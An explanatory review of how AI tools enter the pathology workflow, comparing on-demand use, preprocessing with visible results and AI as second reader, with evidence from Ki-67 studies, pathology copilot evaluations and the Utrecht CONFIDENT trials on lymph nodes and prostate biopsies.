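# AI in the pathology workflow: on-demand use, preprocessing with visible results, and AI as second reader

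## How an algorithm fits into a pathologist's reading of a case

For more than a century, pathologists have diagnosed cancer and many other diseases by examining thin slices of tissue through a microscope. A growing number of laboratories now scan their glass slides so that pathologists can read them on a screen, and software can analyse the scanned images as well. Most of this software uses machine learning. Developers train an algorithm on large numbers of slides until it can mark areas that look like cancer, count cells or propose a tumour grade. *Digitization of Pathology Labs* (Schwen, Kiehl and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 127 laboratories in Asia and Europe, of which 72 had introduced digital slide reading and only 23 had introduced computer-aided reading.

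A laboratory that acquires an algorithm has to decide when the pathologist will see its results. The pathologist can run it on demand, see its results on opening the case, or read the case first and have the algorithm check the diagnosis afterwards. The same software may be used in all three ways, but the timing affects which errors it helps to correct, which new ones it causes, and how far the diagnosis remains the pathologist's own judgement.

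### A prostate biopsy from needle to report

When prostate cancer is suspected, the laboratory usually receives a set of needle cores, often ten or twelve thin cylinders of tissue that a urologist has taken from different parts of the gland. Technicians fix the cores in formalin, embed them in wax, cut sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, the routine stain, which colours cell nuclei blue and most other tissue pink. A scanner then turns each glass slide into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. Scanning can introduce errors. Schwen and colleagues collected reports of focus errors in 0.5 to 3.5% of slides, and in one series of more than 2.2 million scans the scanner had skipped some tissue in 0.27%, so that neither the pathologist nor the algorithm could find a tumour in the missing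 tissue from the image.

In the first reading, the pathologist moves across the slide at low magnification, where the arrangement of the glands is visible, and zooms in on whatever looks unusual. Zarella, McClintock and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and digital pathology*, describe this as a trade-off between detail and field of view, and note that algorithms face a similar one. A whole-slide image is too large to process in one piece, so the software cuts it into small tiles and combines the results, sometimes from thousands of tiles, into a single result for the slide. It analyses every tile, whereas the pathologist examines closely only the areas that looked unusual at low magnification.

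If the routine stain leaves doubt, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry (IHC), an additional stain that uses antibodies to colour particular proteins. Benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells, which cancerous glands typically lack. Antibodies against the proteins p63 and CK5 show that layer, and an antibody against AMACR tends to colour the cancer cells. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* (2022), Flach, Fransen and colleagues at the University Medical Center Utrecht note that guidelines do not necessarily advise the stain where carcinoma is obviously present or absent, but that it helps to assess small foci and the extent of the tumour. Their hospital spent €22,000 on this triple stain for 27 prostate cases in three months.

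The pathologist can also show the case to a colleague. In *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 101 documents, King, Wright and colleagues (2023) emphasise that studies usually compare an algorithm with one pathologist working alone, while real pathologists consult each other and order further tests. Accuracy at a single step may therefore matter less than the accuracy of the whole process. They infer that small, non-specialist departments would gain the most accuracy from an algorithm, while large specialist centres would mainly save work. The case ends with sign-out, when the pathologist releases the final diagnostic report.

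### Overlooked and misjudged

Two different errors can still occur. In the first, the pathologist overlooks a small focus of cancer, perhaps a fraction of a millimetre on one core of twelve, and never views it at high magnification. The viewing software at Utrecht tracks which parts of a slide the reader has viewed and at what magnification, and it flags slides that nobody has reviewed. This guards against leaving tissue unviewed, but presumably does less to stop the reader from overlooking tissue that appeared on the screen.

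In the second, the pathologist sees the focus but misjudges it, for instance by mistaking a few cancerous glands for shrunken benign ones, or the reverse. Grading errors also belong here. The Gleason score grades prostate cancer by how far its glands have lost their normal architecture. It is the most important prognostic marker for patients with prostate cancer, but it varies significantly between observers, as Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*.

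Extra stains and second opinions mostly catch errors in cases where the pathologist already has doubts. An overlooked focus won't prompt an extra stain unless the laboratory routinely stains every apparently negative specimen, which is expensive. An algorithm can flag a slide or case as suspicious even when the pathologist has no doubts. The flag may be enough to correct the error if the pathologist overlooked a focus, but if they saw it and misjudged it, the flag only adds a contrary opinion that they must weigh against their own.

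### Four choices

A laboratory settles four things, more or less deliberately, when it installs an algorithm.

The pathologist may choose the cases an algorithm analyses one by one, or a rule may select them automatically. Angeloni, Rizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology*, built both modes into the information system of a fully digital pathology department in Caltagirone, Sicily, although nobody there based clinical decisions on the results. In what they call the default mode, the arrival of a newly scanned slide triggers the analysis, and a table that links tissue types and stains to algorithms determines which algorithm runs. In the on-demand mode, the pathologist chooses an algorithm from a drop-down menu. If a clerk registers a specimen under the wrong tissue type, the default mode will run the wrong algorithm. Flach and colleagues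 warn that where the records do not identify the right slides, the laboratory must analyse every slide that might qualify and pay for the computing power.

The laboratory also decides when the analysis runs. In Caltagirone the median request took about two and a half minutes and the slowest more than seventeen. Such delays do not matter if the analysis runs overnight, but they are a nuisance when the pathologist has the case open. Running it on request lets the pathologist limit the analysis to the relevant area of the relevant slide, but Flach and colleagues acknowledge that hand-picking an area can bias the result, for example when counting dividing cells. They expect background analysis of whole slides to become the default, provided the results are ready when the pathologist opens the case.

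The laboratory decides when the algorithm analyses a slide and, separately, when the pathologist sees the result. The analysis can finish overnight, for example, and the laboratory can still hide the result until the afternoon. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* describes a viewer for skin tumours in which the algorithm has already analysed the slide, but its findings stay hidden until the pathologist opens an overlay from the menu. A laboratory that tried the algorithm in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning Approach to Differentiate Bowen's Disease and Seborrheic Keratosis* ran it in the background on a daily selection of cases, and its dermatopathologists looked at the results only after the day's routine work.

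The laboratory also decides whether the pathologist must respond to the algorithm's output. The pathologist can ignore a coloured overlay, but an alert can hold up the report until the pathologist has looked again and recorded a decision.

### The designs that result

Schwen and colleagues treat the second and third of these choices as separate. They distinguish analyses that run on demand from precomputed ones and, separately, results that appear immediately from results that a "second read" system shows only if they differ substantially from the human assessment. Combined with the other two choices, these distinctions give three main designs and a fourth that falls between them.

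| Design | Which cases | When the analysis runs | When the pathologist sees the result | Must the pathologist respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand use | Those the pathologist selects, or all eligible cases if the laboratory computes ahead | Usually on request | Only on asking | No |
| Preprocessing with visible results | All eligible cases | Before the case is opened | During the first reading | Not formally, though the result is hard to ignore |
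| Preprocessing with hidden results | All eligible cases | Before the case is opened | After a first assessment | Depends on the laboratory's rules |
| AI as second reader | All eligible cases, or a subset such as those called benign | Before or after the diagnosis | After the diagnosis, where the two disagree | Yes: look again, then keep or change the diagnosis |

The skin-tumour viewer counts as on-demand use even though its analysis runs early, because the pathologist may open the overlay at any time from the start. Preprocessing with hidden results, the design of the commercial prostate-cancer detector Paige Prostate, requires the pathologist to make a first assessment before the result appears. This design differs less from AI as second reader. The pathologist consults the algorithm's result while still working towards a diagnosis, whereas a second reader checks a diagnosis already made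 and need not interrupt the pathologist if it agrees.

Most pathology papers distinguish only two modes of use. Flach and colleagues contrast on-demand with background analysis, and Angeloni and colleagues contrast on-demand with default modes. Angeloni and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by van Diest and colleagues in the journal *Histopathology*, which they say describes two modes, one automatic and one triggered when needed. Zarella and colleagues come closest to a threefold division. They write that a single algorithm for detecting and grading cancer can be a screening tool, an interactive guide or a virtual second opinion, and that a laboratory must validate each intended use separately and include the pathologist's behaviour in the test. However, their screening tool sorts cases before the pathologist reads them, so their three uses only partly match the designs in the table.

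Radiologists have used computer aids for longer and have their own terms for these designs, which Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024) set out in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. With a concurrent reader, the radiologist refers to the algorithm's results while reading the images. This corresponds to preprocessing with visible results. With a second reader, the radiologist reads the images without the algorithm and then reviews them again with it. This term covers both AI as second reader and preprocessing with hidden results, because it applies whether or not the first reading produced a finished diagnosis. With a first reader, the algorithm goes through the images alone and the radiologist then judges the candidates it picked out. None of the designs in the table works this way, although preprocessing with visible results can become similar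 if a hurried pathologist looks only at the marked areas. The scheme has no separate category for on-demand use.

Some authors go further and propose that algorithms exclude benign slides, so that no pathologist reads them. This would replace the pathologist's reading of those slides rather than assist it.

### Counting errors, and causing them

Two figures describe how often a reader is right. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader calls cancer, and specificity is the share of benign cases that the reader calls benign. If 40 of 100 biopsies contain cancer and the pathologist reports it in 38 of them, sensitivity is 95%. If the pathologist correctly reports 57 of the other 60 as benign, specificity is also 95%. Both figures can also be calculated for an algorithm alone or for a pathologist and an algorithm together, and the combined performance is what matters to the patient.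 Developers can usually raise an algorithm's sensitivity by making it flag weaker signs of cancer, but this also produces more false alarms.

Both figures can be calculated only if the correct answer is known. Flach and colleagues observe that tumour detection has a reference standard in current practice, such as IHC on all negative cases, while grading has none. It is therefore much easier to measure how many cancers an algorithm helps find than how many grades it helps correct.

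Displaying the algorithm's answer can also produce errors that the pathologist would not have made alone. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking. A pathologist who has seen an algorithm get several hundred biopsies right may only glance at the next one it labels benign. If the pathologist therefore misses a small cancer that the algorithm did not mark, that is an omission error. A commission error occurs when, for example, the algorithm marks some shrunken benign glands as cancer and the pathologist follows it and reports cancer. This is also a negative consultation if the pathologist had first, independently and correctly, judged the glands benign and then changed that judgement because of the algorithm.

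Anchoring is the pull of the first information received on the final judgement, and it occurs with or without AI. A request form that reads "strong suspicion of cancer" can bias a pathologist's reading of a few doubtful glands. Many pathologists guard against this by looking at the tissue before they read the clinical details. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning Approach to Differentiate Bowen's Disease and Seborrheic Keratosis* recommends the same order with an algorithm, so that pathologists form an opinion before comparing it with the algorithm's result. But that first opinion is also an anchor, and a pathologist who has just settled on "benign" may be inclined to dismiss a correct alert.

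King, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, interviewed 20 consultants and 5 trainees in the north of England. Some feared that marks on a slide would draw attention away from unmarked areas, and one wanted to read each case "blind" and then use the algorithm as a check. Many preferred to call it up themselves, at least at first, but most would accept automatic analysis for some tasks because it is more efficient. None of them had worked with such tools, so these views are expectations. In a narrative review, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, Bani (2026) warns that showing suggestions too early can cause automation bias. He advises pathologists to read the case independently first and to record every case in which they override the algorithm.

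One reason for the pathologist to read the case first without the algorithm is that the two are then less likely to miss the same cancer. If a pathologist misses 5 cancers in 100 and an algorithm misses 4, and the two sets of misses are unrelated, both will miss about 1 cancer in 500. This is the best case, because a tiny or atypical focus is likely to be hard for both, so some misses will coincide however the workflow is designed. Seeing the algorithm's answer before looking can also make the pathologist more likely to miss the cancers it missed. However, a full reading without help gives up any time the algorithm's marks might have saved in the search.

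## On-demand use: the pathologist decides when to ask

When a laboratory provides an algorithm on demand, pathologists read each case as usual and run the software only if they want its result. If they don't run it, it has no effect on the case. To use it, they select a slide or draw a box round part of one, choose a tool from a menu, wait for the analysis and read the output, which may be a number, a coloured overlay or a few sentences of text.

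### Counting cells

Counting cells is the simplest on-demand use. Ki-67 is a protein found in the nuclei of proliferating cells. An antibody stain turns those nuclei brown, and the Ki-67 proliferation index is the percentage of tumour nuclei that take up the stain. In breast cancer, a high index is associated with poorer survival. The index can also affect treatment. Regulators in the United States and Canada, for example, approved the drug abemaciclib for a group of high-risk early breast cancers with an index of at least 20%. An international working group recommends counting at least 500 tumour cells by hand, which is slow. According to *Automated Assessment of Ki-67 Labeling Index Using Cell-Level Detection and Classification*, pathologists typically select regions and count the nuclei there or estimate the index by eye.

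With an on-demand tool, the pathologist looks for a "hot spot" (an area with many brown nuclei), marks it and requests a count. The software can colour the nuclei it counted as positive differently from those it counted as negative, so the pathologist can check the result against the tissue.

Such a count can be a real help. In *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments* (Dy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 90 pathologists scored ten small cores of breast cancer online, once with the software's count and once without. With the count, their average error fell from 5.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The median time saving was a modest 11.9%. Three of the cores had a true index between 23% and 29%, and the pathologists' average score for each was below the 20%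 cut-off without the count and above it with the count.

The pathologists also followed the software when it was wrong. On one core it gave 33.9% when the true figure was 27.8%, and their average score with its help was 32.3%. This was still closer to the true figure than the 19.6% they averaged without it.

These results probably make on-demand counting look somewhat better than it is. The researchers excluded 26 of 116 participants for making an error of more than 20 points on any one core. More importantly, the count appeared automatically, and the cores were so small that nobody had to choose a hot spot. *Ki-67 Proliferation Index in Pulmonary Neuroendocrine Neoplasms* has a similar limitation, noted in the paper, because its four pathologists all counted within the same predefined area. In routine practice the choice of area may vary, and two pathologists who mark different areas of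 a tumour can get different percentages even if the software counts perfectly.

### Putting questions to an assistant

Conversational assistants, often called copilots, extend on-demand use from counts to open questions. The pathologist gives the software one or more images and types a question about them. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* gives the examples of asking how many dividing cells are in a field and whether anything suggests that the tumour has invaded a vessel. The same review warns that these systems can confidently describe features that are not in the image.

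PathChat was developed in Faisal Mahmood's laboratory at Mass General Brigham. According to SelectScience's *Modella AI’s generative AI co-pilot PathChat receives FDA breakthrough device designation*, a research version can discuss a region, a slide or a whole case and suggest further tests. FMAI Hub's *PathChat DX granted “Breakthrough Device” Designation by the FDA* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave another version, PathChat DX, breakthrough status in January 2025. That status speeds up the agency's review but does not authorise the product's sale. Techcyte, which offers PathChat on its pathology platform, states that PathChat is for research only and not for clinical diagnosis. Bani's 2026 review likewise describes most multimodal models and software agents in pathology as investigational.

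The most informative test so far, *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026), compared three models with 31 pathologists and trainees. The models were PathChat+, a version of PathChat, and two general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered up to six questions, ranging from the type of tissue to the diagnosis, about each of 300 cases from six countries, covering 130 diagnoses. The pathologists and trainees answered the same questions on subsets of the cases. PathChat+ showed no statistically significant difference from subspecialty experts on four of six tasks, Gemini on two and GPT-5 on one. The comparison with experts used only 115 cases, with one expert per case, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models and experts are equally good.

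The models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5 classified 33.5% of the malignant lesions as benign, compared with 10.8% for PathChat+ and 8.9% for Gemini. Gemini classified 19.6% of the benign lesions as malignant, compared with 16.1% for PathChat+ and 10.7% for GPT-5. A pathologist who asks GPT-5 about a worrying lesion therefore runs a much higher risk of false reassurance than one who asks Gemini, and needs to know this to interpret the answer.

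Pathologists who use AI on demand would mostly ask about hard cases. Lems and colleagues included only cases that a pathologist could diagnose from routinely stained slides, without the extra tests that doubtful cases often need. Ten of the tumours were in situ (not yet invasive) or of uncertain behaviour, and PathChat+ classified none of them correctly. None of the models matched the experts on rare cancers. An assistant's average accuracy over a broad set of cases may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases pathologists ask about.

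An early mistake can also affect later answers in the same conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini did better on multiple-choice questions when each question was asked alone than when it followed earlier questions and answers about the same case. Both misdiagnosed one actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin lesion, and then declined to answer the next question because it did not fit their diagnosis. Lems and colleagues compare this to anchoring in pathologists, though they regard the interpretation as exploratory.

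### Why pathologists want to choose

The best argument for on-demand use comes from pathologists. King and colleagues interviewed 25 of them from five National Health Service trusts that together serve more than 2.3 million people. This was a convenience sample, since all five trusts already belonged to a programme that introduces digital pathology and develops AI tools. Nine of the consultants were generalists and eleven were specialists, but only four, all specialists, reported cases from digital slides.

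Many interviewees preferred AI that they could call up, because they wanted the pathologist to remain in charge, with the AI helping. Several expected to need it only for particular tasks or difficult cases. One described a renal tumour that had proved too difficult to diagnose. By the time the interviewee consulted the AI, only a few possibilities would remain, and its opinion might help to decide between them. Pathologists consult colleagues in a similar way. In the literature review that preceded the interviews, King and colleagues found proposals for AI to serve as a colleague who never tires and has no rank to defer to, but little about how pathologists would respond to this.

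The third reason was doubt that an automatic system would take proper account of context. Pathologists consider the patient's age, history and treatment when they interpret tissue, and they allow for a poor stain or an inadequate sample. One interviewee wondered whether the software would call an incomplete section of a lymph node negative simply because there was nothing in it.

This last reason is weaker than it looks, because an algorithm that doesn't use the patient's history has the same limitation when a pathologist runs it on demand. On-demand use does let the pathologist skip the tool when they recognise that a case is unsuitable. They can also discount an automatic result for the same reason, but only after seeing it.

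Most interviewees would also accept automatic AI for some tasks, once it had been thoroughly evaluated. They suggested that it could screen out normal biopsies, order extra stains before the pathologist opened the case, count cells, or check for features that the pathologist had missed. Some wanted to call the software up themselves only at first, perhaps to get to know it before trusting it to run automatically. King and colleagues recommend settings that let each pathologist control which kinds of support they receive and when.

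### An experiment with on-demand advice

Asking for advice might also make people more critical of it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, using a task unrelated to pathology. They recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed the results of 199. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

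A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it proposed replacing another ingredient that contained few carbohydrates anyway. In two versions the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, and one of these also warned participants when the AI was uncertain. The other three versions were what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision:

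- In the on-demand version, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In the update version, they made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- In the wait version, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Another version had no AI. Each participant worked through two blocks of twelve scored questions, with a different version in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block.

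| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | On-demand, update and wait combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredient and replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
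| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants using them still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all questions, they did no better than participants who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

The evidence that users like the forcing designs less is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants found these designs significantly more complex, but the differences in preference and trust were not statistically significant in the whole group. They were significant among people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort. These participants rated how much they wanted to use the forcing designs at 3.44, against 3.75 for the immediate suggestions, although they also benefited most from the forcing designs. Across participants, a stronger preference for a system went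 with worse performance when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between designs that people like and designs that protect them from bad advice.

There is less evidence for on-demand use specifically. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but their main figures for overreliance combine all three, so they do not show how much the button contributed. The button also may not have made anyone think harder. Participants who did not click could not be misled by a wrong suggestion they never saw, and without the number of clicks, nobody can tell whether this or more careful thought explains the result. The participants were also laypeople with little at stake. Experiments with clinical images have tested the order of display on tasks closer to the pathologist's.

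### The slides nobody asks about

Every meal in the experiment contained one ingredient to find, and the participants knew it, so they had a reason to ask for help with every picture. A pathologist who has overlooked a tiny focus of cancer in a prostate biopsy believes the slide is benign and has no such reason. The main objection to on-demand use is that it hardly helps with cancers the pathologist has overlooked, although it does help when the pathologist is in doubt.

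Three things must happen before an on-demand tool corrects an error. The pathologist has to ask about the slide, the tool has to give the right answer, and the pathologist has to accept it. The share of errors corrected is therefore the product of three proportions:

share corrected = share asked about × share of those the tool gets right × share of right answers accepted

Suppose pathologists consult the tool on 5% of the slides where they have overlooked a cancer, the tool finds the cancer in 98% of those, and the pathologists always accept a correct finding. The tool then corrects 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9%, of the oversights. A perfect tool would correct only 5%. These numbers are invented, but a more accurate algorithm does little for on-demand use as long as pathologists rarely ask. The same applies when a pathologist has seen a focus and confidently misjudged it.

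How serious this is depends on the task. With Ki-67, pathologists know from the start that they need a number, so they know when to ask. Some of King and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that kidney and breast tumours are usually well defined and easy to find. Any doubt is more likely to be about what the tumour is. The same interviewees considered prostate lesions harder to pick out and expected software that marks suspicious areas to help more there. On-demand use is poorly suited to marking suspicious areas. It also leaves open whether a pathologist is to blame for not using a tool that would have found the cancer.

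The size of the gap depends on how often pathologists ask and about which cases, and none of these studies measured either. King and colleagues interviewed people who had never had such a tool, Dy and colleagues displayed the count automatically, and Lems and colleagues fixed the questions in advance. Buçinca and colleagues gave participants a button but do not report how often they clicked it. A laboratory with an on-demand tool could find out by logging each request and checking how many of the diagnoses it later corrected had involved a request. The log should also show whether a wait of a few minutes, like that in Caltagirone, discourages requests.

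A laboratory could require pathologists to run the tool on every slide they consider benign. That would close much of the gap, but it would remove the choice that made the design attractive and in effect turn the tool into a second reader.

Newer assistants may narrow the gap in other ways. According to *A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology* (2025), the accuracy reported for the original PathChat came from regions that experts had selected. In the *DALPHIN* comparison, too, the pathologist who contributed each case chose the images knowing the diagnosis, so both evaluations tested the assistants on lesions that someone had already found. *PathStream* (2026) describes an assistant that follows the pathologist's movements across the slide and comments on some views as they appear, without waiting for a question. It might draw attention to a focus that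 was on the screen but went unnoticed, though not to one in tissue that the pathologist never viewed. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models*, Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues (2025) present a system that lets a general-purpose model choose which parts of the slide to examine, and at what magnification. Such a model could find a focus that the pathologist had missed, but in an on-demand workflow the pathologist would still have to decide to run it on that slide.

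## Preprocessing with visible results: the Utrecht trials

Preprocessing with visible results avoids the main weakness of on-demand use, because pathologists don't have to request a result for each slide. The marks or scores are already there when they open the case. On a twelve-core prostate biopsy, for example, the software might label three slides suspicious and mark the most suspicious spot on each. The pathologist can go straight to those spots, decide whether they are cancer and then read the rest of the tissue.

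The best argument for this design is that it helps pathologists find small foci. A cluster of tumour cells half a millimetre across is easy to miss at low magnification, and a mark draws attention to it during a reading the pathologist has to do anyway. A second reader could catch the same cluster, but the pathologist would have to return to a case they had already diagnosed. Finding the cluster on the routine stain also avoids the need to search for it with IHC, which saves the cost of the stain and a wait of a few hours to a day. If the marks are mostly right, reading the slide should be quicker too.

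University Medical Center Utrecht had a financial reason to test this. Flach and colleagues reported in 2022 that their hospital had spent more than €13,000 on IHC to find nine lymph-node metastases in 68 breast cancer patients, and that oncologists considered six of the nine irrelevant to treatment. The department ran two prospective trials, both named CONFIDENT, one on lymph nodes from breast cancer patients and the other on prostate biopsies.

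### Lymph nodes in breast cancer

The sentinel nodes are the first lymph nodes to receive fluid draining from a tumour, so surgeons remove them to see whether the cancer has spread. Pathologists classify any tumour deposits they find there by size. Macrometastases measure at least 2 mm, micrometastases measure between 0.2 and 2 mm, and isolated tumour cells form clusters of no more than 0.2 mm. The two larger kinds usually lead to further treatment, but isolated tumour cells do so only in patients who had treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery.

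About two thirds of sentinel nodes contain no metastasis, which makes the search tedious. Dutch guidelines require immunohistochemistry (IHC) whenever the pathologist finds no metastasis on the routine stain. Pathologists in Utrecht examine five levels of each tissue block, so a negative specimen needs about nine extra slides at roughly €25 each.

*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trial, which tested Visiopharm's Metastasis Detection app, a commercial algorithm that outlines suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from high to low probability. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the department alternated every two weeks between reading with and without the app. The same team of five breast pathologists read all the specimens, 100 in the AI group and 90 in the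 control group.

The app analysed the slides before the pathologist made the first assessment with the output available. To see the outlines, pathologists had to open a viewer from their usual image software, and they could use the app as they pleased. Four of the five used it, and the participants said they checked every outline on every slide unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. The trial belongs in this section because the pathologists treated the results as part of the first reading, although its design also resembles on-demand use with the analysis done in advance. The trial did not prescribe whether they looked at the tissue or the outlines first.

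The main outcome was the share of detected metastases for which the pathologist needed IHC. This was 10 of 25 in the AI group and 15 of 34 in the control group, which is no detectable difference (relative risk 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.65). However, the AI group happened to include more isolated tumour cells, which pathologists can rarely find without IHC, and far fewer macrometastases, which they rarely miss. After adjustment for size, the relative risk was 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88), a significant reduction. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends on it and comes from only 59 metastases.

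The figures by size are easier to interpret.

| Size of metastasis | Found on the routine stain without AI | Found on the routine stain with AI | Outlined by the algorithm, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 18 |
| Micrometastases | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 24 |
| Macrometastases | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |

Most of the benefit that matters for treatment came from micrometastases, although the numbers are too small to establish a difference for that group alone. Pathologists with the app still missed two micrometastases on the routine stain. One lay in tissue damaged by surgical cautery and was visible only on the IHC slides. The algorithm had outlined the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked it. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that the pathologist skipped the outline because of its colour. That would be understandable,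 since where the algorithm raised false alarms, pathologists had to review an average of 7.1 yellow, 1.7 orange and 1.7 red outlines per slide, mostly round blood vessels, nerves and other harmless structures. A nine-slide specimen could have more than ninety. The algorithm had also outlined isolated tumour cells in five specimens in the AI group, but the pathologists found such cells in only three, so they passed over at least two more correct outlines.

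Pathologists were faster with the app, averaging 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen compared with 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, even though the timed specimens in the AI group had more slides. But the researcher timing them with a stopwatch took only 27 measurements, 23 of them from one pathologist. The pathologists also all knew that IHC would follow a negative reading, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues acknowledge that they might look harder without that backup.

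They estimate that the trial saved about €3,000 in stains, not counting the price of the software, which the hospital had bought as part of a package. Based on informal talks with vendors, they consider €1 to €3 per image a reasonable price, easily outweighed by the €25 saved on each stain avoided. That comparison is too favourable, because the software has to analyse every slide, while the laboratory avoids the stain on only a few specimens. At those prices, analysing the roughly 945 slides in the AI group would have cost between about €900 and €2,800, and the higher figure would cancel most of the saving.

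### Prostate biopsies

The second trial used Paige Prostate Detect, which labels each slide as suspicious or not and puts a crosshair on the most suspicious spot. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, again alternated every two weeks between the two ways of working. They included 237 slides from 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer.

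The output appears at a different time than in the manufacturer's own design, preprocessing with hidden results. In *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues describe a protocol in which pathologists read the routine slides once, "assisted by the output" of the algorithm, without first having to commit to a diagnosis. The same product can thus be used in two designs, and evidence from one does not automatically apply to the other. Paige funded the research.

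The effect on staining was larger than in the lymph-node trial. The relative risk of using IHC per detected cancer was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72) when counted by patient and 0.41 (0.29 to 0.52) when counted by slide. The trial saved €1,700, or 34 stains at €50 each.

Some of this reduction may have come from a change in the rules for ordering stains. According to the trial's abstract, pathologists in the control group assessed the biopsies using both the routine stain and IHC, whereas those in the AI group ordered IHC only as needed and for every slide on which they saw no cancer. If the control group received IHC routinely, stopping that practice would have reduced staining even without AI. The protocol suggests a smaller difference between the groups, since it describes the control group as following the existing workflow and provides for IHC when the pathologist finds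 no tumour or is in doubt. A third group that ordered IHC only as needed, without AI, would have separated the effect of the ordering rules from that of the AI.

Median reading time was 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 seconds without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that visible results save reading time. Pathologists using AI were confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses, against 56% in the control group. Flach and colleagues conclude that the AI-assisted workflow maintained diagnostic safety standards, but they do not report in the abstract how many cancers the assisted pathologists missed on the routine stain.

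### What a fall in staining can show

Both trials kept IHC as a backup for cancers that an assisted pathologist overlooked on the routine stain. If a pathologist misses a micrometastasis and IHC then reveals it, the patient still gets the correct diagnosis, but later and at greater cost than if the pathologist had found it at once with the algorithm's help. The fall in staining is therefore an efficiency result. Pathologists reached the diagnosis more often from the routine slides alone, but this doesn't show that more patients ended up with the correct diagnosis.

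Staining all negative cases provides some evidence about safety because it reveals most of the cancers that the assisted pathologists missed, including the two micrometastases that van Dooijeweert and colleagues reported. It does not reveal false positives, because nobody in the lymph-node trial ordered a confirmatory stain after a pathologist had reported a metastasis. If a pathologist had mistaken a marked cluster of benign cells for cancer, the trial would have counted it as a metastasis found without IHC, which would have improved the main result. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider such errors very rare, citing a retrospective study of the same algorithm by Challa and colleagues in which one of three assisted pathologists made a single false-positive diagnosis in 102 cases and the other two made none.

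Greater confidence is just as ambiguous in the prostate trial, because anything that makes pathologists more certain will reduce staining, whether or not their certainty is justified. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a 2026 scoping review, says CONFIDENT-P and related studies indicate that AI can reduce IHC "while maintaining diagnostic safety". That is fair as long as laboratories keep staining the cases that the pathologist considers negative.

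Most of the projected savings would require laboratories to stop using IHC on every negative case. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues calculate that a laboratory would save €1,500 to €3,500 per 100 lymph-node specimens if it kept staining all negative cases, and €7,500 to €12,500 if it stained them only in patients who had received treatment before surgery. They favour the second policy, arguing that the algorithm missed no micrometastasis visible on the routine slides and that isolated tumour cells do not affect treatment in patients who went straight to surgery. They add that IHC can also miss tumour cells, because five routine and five IHC sections together cover only about a tenth of a tissue block.

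They also concede that zero misses in 24 micrometastases does not rule out occasional misses. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. More importantly, the safety of this policy depends on the pathologist and the algorithm together, and the assisted pathologists missed two of ten micrometastases. The trial is much stronger evidence for using the algorithm with the stain as a backup than for removing the backup.

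### Results from other laboratories

Earlier work had suggested that visible assistance could make prostate reporting more efficient. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, Eloy, Marques and colleagues (2023) reported shorter reading times, fewer extra stains and fewer requests for second opinions. The later Utrecht trial differed mainly in finding no reduction in reading time in routine work.

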